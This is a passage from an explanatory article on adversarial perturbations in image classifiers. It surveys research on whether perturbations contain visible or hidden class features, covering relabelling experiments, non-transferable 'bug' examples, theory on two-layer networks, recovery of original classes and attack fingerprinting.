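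The method resembles averaging over networks, in which Menn and colleagues varied the network but kept the photograph the same, so features of the photographed object added up. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues instead varied the image and kept the target the same, so features of the target could add up while anything specific to one image faded. Both results suggest that faint, recognisable features can build up when many perturbations share them. But repeated refinement can also strengthen features that would barely be present in an ordinary perturbation, so the final picture doesn't show what a single targeted attack on one photograph contains.

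### Targeted perturbations that follow the original

Some targeted perturbations show the layout of the original photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made against a convolutional network with those made against a self-attention network, which, like a vision transformer, can relate distant parts of an image directly. The self-attention perturbations lined up with edges in the original photograph, and an edge detector found significantly more edges in them than in the convolutional network's perturbations.

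When 396 participants compared the two kinds of perturbation on the same photograph, they more often chose the self-attention version as more like the target. Their preference correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength (0.16). An outline of the original object therefore does not prove that the perturbation mainly suppresses the original class. An attack may alter an omelette's edges because that is the easiest way to make it look like something else.

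Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, show a perturbation that resembles the original image more strongly. They altered a photograph of a butterfly on pink flowers so that an AI model that describes images would report a train in a rocky canyon. When they multiplied the perturbation by ten and displayed zero as mid-grey, its patterns followed the butterfly's wings, the flower petals and the stem. A separate map of the size of the changes was blocky, with the largest changes over the butterfly and petals. They describe no shape resembling a train.

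Simple masking doesn't appear to explain the butterfly's outline either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported that all three colour channels mostly rose on the butterfly and flowers and fell in the background. If the butterfly and flowers were brighter than their surroundings, this pattern would be a faint positive copy of the scene. Many of the changes were close to 15 brightness levels in either direction, too large for the magnified display to show their exact size.

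The match is also partly deliberate, because the method allows larger changes in selected regions of the original photograph. This can put the butterfly's outline in the difference image whatever the target class is. The map is only one example, but it shows that a targeted perturbation can look more like the original scene than like the target class.

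## Can a perturbation hold class information that people cannot see?

A network can learn to recognise a class from perturbations in which people see no trace of it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on photographs whose labels looked wrong to people.

### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a target class for each training photograph and added a small perturbation that made the network predict that class. Then they relabelled the photograph with the target class, so one that still looked like a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained a new network from scratch only on these relabelled photographs and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

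They chose the targets in two ways. Under the random scheme, a frog could get any label, so what people see in a photograph doesn't help predict its label. Under the fixed scheme, every class had its own target, so all frogs might be labelled "truck". Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table shows accuracy on clean test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

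| Training photographs | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbation connects the frog labelled "truck" to trucks, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of trucks.

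The fixed scheme gives lower scores but is the harder test. A network that learned only from what people can see would call every clean frog a truck and score about 0%. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) report that the new network scored 0.71% under their fixed scheme on MNIST digits when the attack could change only a few pixels. A score of 43.7% on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the perturbations often outweighed a visible object that pointed to the wrong class.

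Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, where y is the correct label for image x. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker perturbs every image to make y × f(x) as low as possible. If the average is 0.2 and the permitted perturbations can lower it by 0.5, to −0.3, the feature is useful but not robust. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

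This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on fixed-target photographs made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs.

The experiment doesn't show that the perturbations would look like noise in a difference image. Ilyas and colleagues noted that the altered photographs were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but this only means the perturbations were hard to see at their actual strength. The researchers did not amplify the perturbations and ask people to name the target class.

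### Could visible features explain the result?

An attack towards "truck" might add a faint wheel to the frog. Under the random scheme, nothing else in the photographs predicts the labels, so the new network could learn to recognise trucks from such wheels. Gabriel Goh examined this possibility, which he called robust feature leakage, in a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal *Distill*. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that leaked robust features could explain a small part of the accuracy under the random scheme. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the fixed scheme, because a faint wheel would have to outweigh a clearly visible frog.

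Goh also pointed out that a feature can meet the definition of "useful but non-robust" without containing hidden class information. For example, a network's truck feature might combine a reliable wheel detector with an accidental sensitivity to a meaningless pattern. An attack could then activate the feature with the pattern alone. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their results rule this out as the whole explanation, because a new network that learned only the meaningless pattern would not recognise clean trucks, which don't contain it.

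Menn and colleagues argued, as a partial explanation, that the perturbations contain features people can identify and that these features match the new labels, so the network can learn from them. Their evidence for this is thin. VGG-16 identified single-network perturbations no better than chance, and the relabelling experiment used such perturbations. The VGG-16 test also concerned the original class and untargeted attacks, whereas the new network had to learn the target class.

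The masking effect alone can't explain the result, because a faint negative of a frog doesn't indicate whether the new label is "truck" or "ship". The features would have to come from the generation effect, which Menn and colleagues showed only for similar classes. Most pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and trucks, are much less alike.

Still, a network could learn a feature from thousands of perturbations even if the feature is unreadable in any one of them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class. If each perturbation towards "truck" contained the same truck-like pattern at 2% of the strength of independent noise, averaging 5,000 of them would make the pattern about 1.4 times as strong as the noise. Training can accumulate a weak pattern in a similar way, though it isn't simple averaging. Menn and colleagues could therefore be right even though VGG-16 failed to classify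 single perturbations. The same calculation applies to a pattern that nobody would recognise as a truck, so the new network's accuracy can't show which kind of pattern it learned.

A related experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can see the features it learned from. They changed a starting photograph until its values in a network's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated photograph, then gave it the second photograph's label. Crawford and colleagues repeated this with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The images made with the ordinary network still looked like the starting photographs, while those made with the adversarially trained network looked related to their new labels. New networks scored 81.5% on clean photographs when trained on the first set and 84.5% when trained on the second, so the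 set without visible features of the new class was almost as good for learning.

### Perturbations that fool a network without class information

Preetum Nakkiran, another participant in the *Distill* discussion, made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn the classes. His attack had to make one network predict the target class while other networks with the same design and training still predicted the original class. A real feature of the target class should affect all these networks, so the attack had to rely on weaknesses specific to the one it targeted.

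Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, using an average of several networks for the second goal. New networks trained on the resulting photographs scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing class information that another network can use.

Perturbations of this kind are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial images still got the target label 95.1% of the time, but those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

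Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and tried to measure how common they are in ordinary targeted attacks. For each successful adversarial example, they compared the average output of four other networks on the original and altered images, then divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the other networks hardly responded to the perturbation. A score of 1 means their outputs changed as much as they would between, say, a real frog and a real truck. The table shows the share of successful examples that scored below 0.1.

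| Largest change to a pixel value, in brightness levels | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when they could change pixel values by only one level, but almost none were when the limit was eight levels. Small perturbations may therefore be the least likely to contain a trace of any class. This would fit the poor results for DeepFool's small perturbations on CIFAR-10, although those attacks were untargeted.

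The score measures class features indirectly, on the assumption that a perturbation contains them if it affects other networks. Crawford and colleagues tested this only with networks of the same design. They also describe bugs and feature-based examples as two ends of a range, so the cutoff of 0.1 is a matter of choice.

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling result geometrically, without assuming that the perturbations contain features of the target class. In their dimpled model, the cat images lie just above the first network's boundary and the guacamole images just below it. An attack pushes each cat image down through the boundary, where it gets the label "guacamole", and each guacamole image up through it, where it gets the label "cat". A new network trained on these altered images can fit them with a boundary much like the first one. The original cat images lie above this new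 boundary, on the "cat" side, so the new network classifies them correctly.

Nakkiran's examples are a problem for this geometric explanation because they also cross the first network's boundary, yet a new network trained on them fails on clean photographs. The explanation could still work if most dimples are in similar positions across networks and Nakkiran's attack avoids the shared dimples. But then something in the training images must determine those positions, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues mean by a feature.

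### Perturbations as sums of training images

Kumano and colleagues worked out what a perturbation contains in a simple case. They considered a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and assumed that its training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two have an inner product close to zero. After long enough training, such a network has a linear boundary. An attack of Euclidean length ε on that boundary gives

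d = ε × t × Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖

where t is the target label, xₖ is training image k, yₖ is its label and λₖ is a positive weight. The sum runs over the whole training set. The attacked image doesn't appear in the formula, so every image with the same target gets the same perturbation.

For example, suppose there are four training images, each with four pixels, only one of them bright. The bright pixel is pixel 1 in one class A image and pixel 2 in the other, and pixels 3 and 4 are the bright ones in the two class B images. With equal weights, an attack that moves any image from A to B darkens pixels 1 and 2 and brightens pixels 3 and 4, all by the same amount. If the attacked image is the one with pixel 1 bright, the perturbation contains a negative of that image, but it also contains an equally strong negative of the other class A image and positives of both class B images.

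The perturbation is therefore a copy of two classes, one negative and one positive, and not of the picture under attack. With 10,000 orthogonal training images of equal length and weight, its cosine with each image would be 0.01 in magnitude. A person looking at the difference image would see 10,000 pictures on top of each other, but a computer with the training images could recover each image's label from the sign of its inner product with the perturbation.

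The formula describes a fixed template, so it can't produce the outline of one particular shark. A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), allows any training images but requires a very wide hidden layer. The perturbation is still a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder that becomes relatively small with long training and many pixels. But the weights also depend on the attacked image, because training images that activate the same hidden units as it does get larger weights.

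This makes the perturbation only slightly more specific to the photograph. For ReLU units without bias terms, the weight depends on the probability that a random unit is active for both images, which is 1/2 for identical images and 1/4 for orthogonal ones. Even if the attacked photograph were in the training set, its weight from this source would be only twice that of an unrelated photograph. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, whose units may respond to more specific shapes and so could favour similar sharks much more strongly.

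Melamed and colleagues showed that an ordinary perturbation can also have a part that comes from leftover initial weights. This part and the sum of training images could both look like static in a difference image, but only the sum would contain class information.

The original formula assumes conditions far from those in practice. It requires the training images to be nearly orthogonal, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, and that many images can't all be nearly orthogonal in 3,072 dimensions. The theory also requires perturbations smaller than usual by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of training images, which is about 220 for CIFAR-10.

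Kumano and colleagues nevertheless found that real networks could learn from many kinds of perturbation. With CIFAR-10 and random targets, new networks reached 77.1% accuracy when the attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean length and 54.9% when it could change only a few pixels. A few altered pixels can hardly form a recognisable image of a truck, so the 54.9% result is good evidence that class information need not be visible. Under the fixed scheme, however, accuracy for few-pixel attacks fell to 16.8%.

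They also added the perturbations to random noise, so the training images contained no photographs. Networks trained on this noise correctly classified 28% to 33% of clean MNIST digits and 26% to 30% of images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural photographs for networks to learn useful features from it. This version of the experiment isolates the perturbation best, but it worked only on simple greyscale images, and people can sometimes see strokes in the perturbations for digits. It therefore doesn't establish that perturbations of colour photographs contain enough class information by themselves.

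### Recovering the original class from the wrong answer

These experiments mostly concern the target class. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the network's original prediction, which is usually the original class if the network is accurate. Their method uses only the wrong label, not the adversarial image or the perturbation.

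The method works like a lookup table. Li and colleagues attacked a set of images and recorded the network's predictions before and after. For each wrong label, they averaged the class probabilities the network had given to the clean versions of the images that received that label. When a new adversarial example gets the same wrong label, the method returns the class with the highest average. If most images misclassified as "chameleon" had started as "tree frog", it would return "tree frog" for every new "chameleon".

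On MNIST, this recovered the original prediction for 40.15% of test images after an untargeted version of the fast gradient sign method. Random guessing among the nine other digits would succeed 11.11% of the time. Li and colleagues also attacked networks that sort photographs into 365 types of scene. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

| Attack | Original prediction recovered | Original prediction among the top five |
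|---|---|---|
| Random target class | 0.31% | 1.37% |
| Least likely class as target | 6.04% | 18.22% |
| Untargeted fast gradient sign method | 16.30% | 37.70% |
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% |
| Guessing | 0.27% | 1.37% |

The method works on untargeted attacks because they tend to end at a class the network already ranked highly for the clean image. DeepFool changed ResNet-50's prediction to its second-ranked class 65.79% of the time, and to one of its second- to fifth-ranked classes 92.10% of the time. When Li and colleagues required an untargeted attack on AlexNet to reach a probability of 90% for the wrong class, recovery fell from 15.80% to 8.29%. They think this requirement forced the attack towards less predictable classes.

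The attacks towards the least likely class show most clearly that recovering the original class doesn't require a resemblance. The target is the class that the network rates least likely for the photograph, so it depends on what the photograph shows. If the least likely class for most beaches is "server room", then a "server room" target is a clue that the photograph shows a beach. A random target gives no such clue, and the method did no better than guessing when targets were random.

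The method never examines the perturbation, so none of this shows that a perturbation lacks a picture of the original class, but it does affect how to interpret recognition tests. In one of Menn and colleagues' examples, a network classified a perturbed image of a tree frog as an African chameleon. A viewer who saw only chameleon-like features in the difference image might still choose "tree frog" from a list without chameleons. Averaging over networks reduces this risk because their wrong answers differ, but a test on single-network perturbations would need to include the wrong class among the choices.

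### Reading the attack instead of the class

Perturbations also contain information unrelated to any class. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to identify the attack from the perturbation alone. They used the fast gradient sign method, two iterative gradient attacks and the Square attack, each with four size limits, as well as a patch attack. The network chose correctly among the 17 possible answers 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

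A network may need only simple features to identify how a perturbation was made. For example, the largest entry in a fast gradient sign perturbation gives the size limit, and the Square attack leaves patches of uniform colour. These features don't show what was in the photograph.

Nicholson and Emanuele also estimated perturbations without the original photographs. They compressed each adversarial image with JPEG and subtracted the result from the uncompressed version. A network trained on these estimates still identified the attack and its setting 85.05% of the time.

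The marks don't depend on attacking one particular network. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) used perturbations made against several networks with several settings. On CIFAR-10, their classifier labelled each image as clean or as the product of one of five attacks. It was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image and 94.2% when also given the perturbation.

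A network trained to name the original class from perturbations could use similar marks. For instance, if DeepFool needed larger perturbations for lemons than for sharks, a network could tell the two apart by the size of the perturbation alone, without detecting features of either object. Scaling all the perturbations to the same size would remove that clue but might leave others. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because the new network has to classify clean photographs, which contain no marks from an attack.
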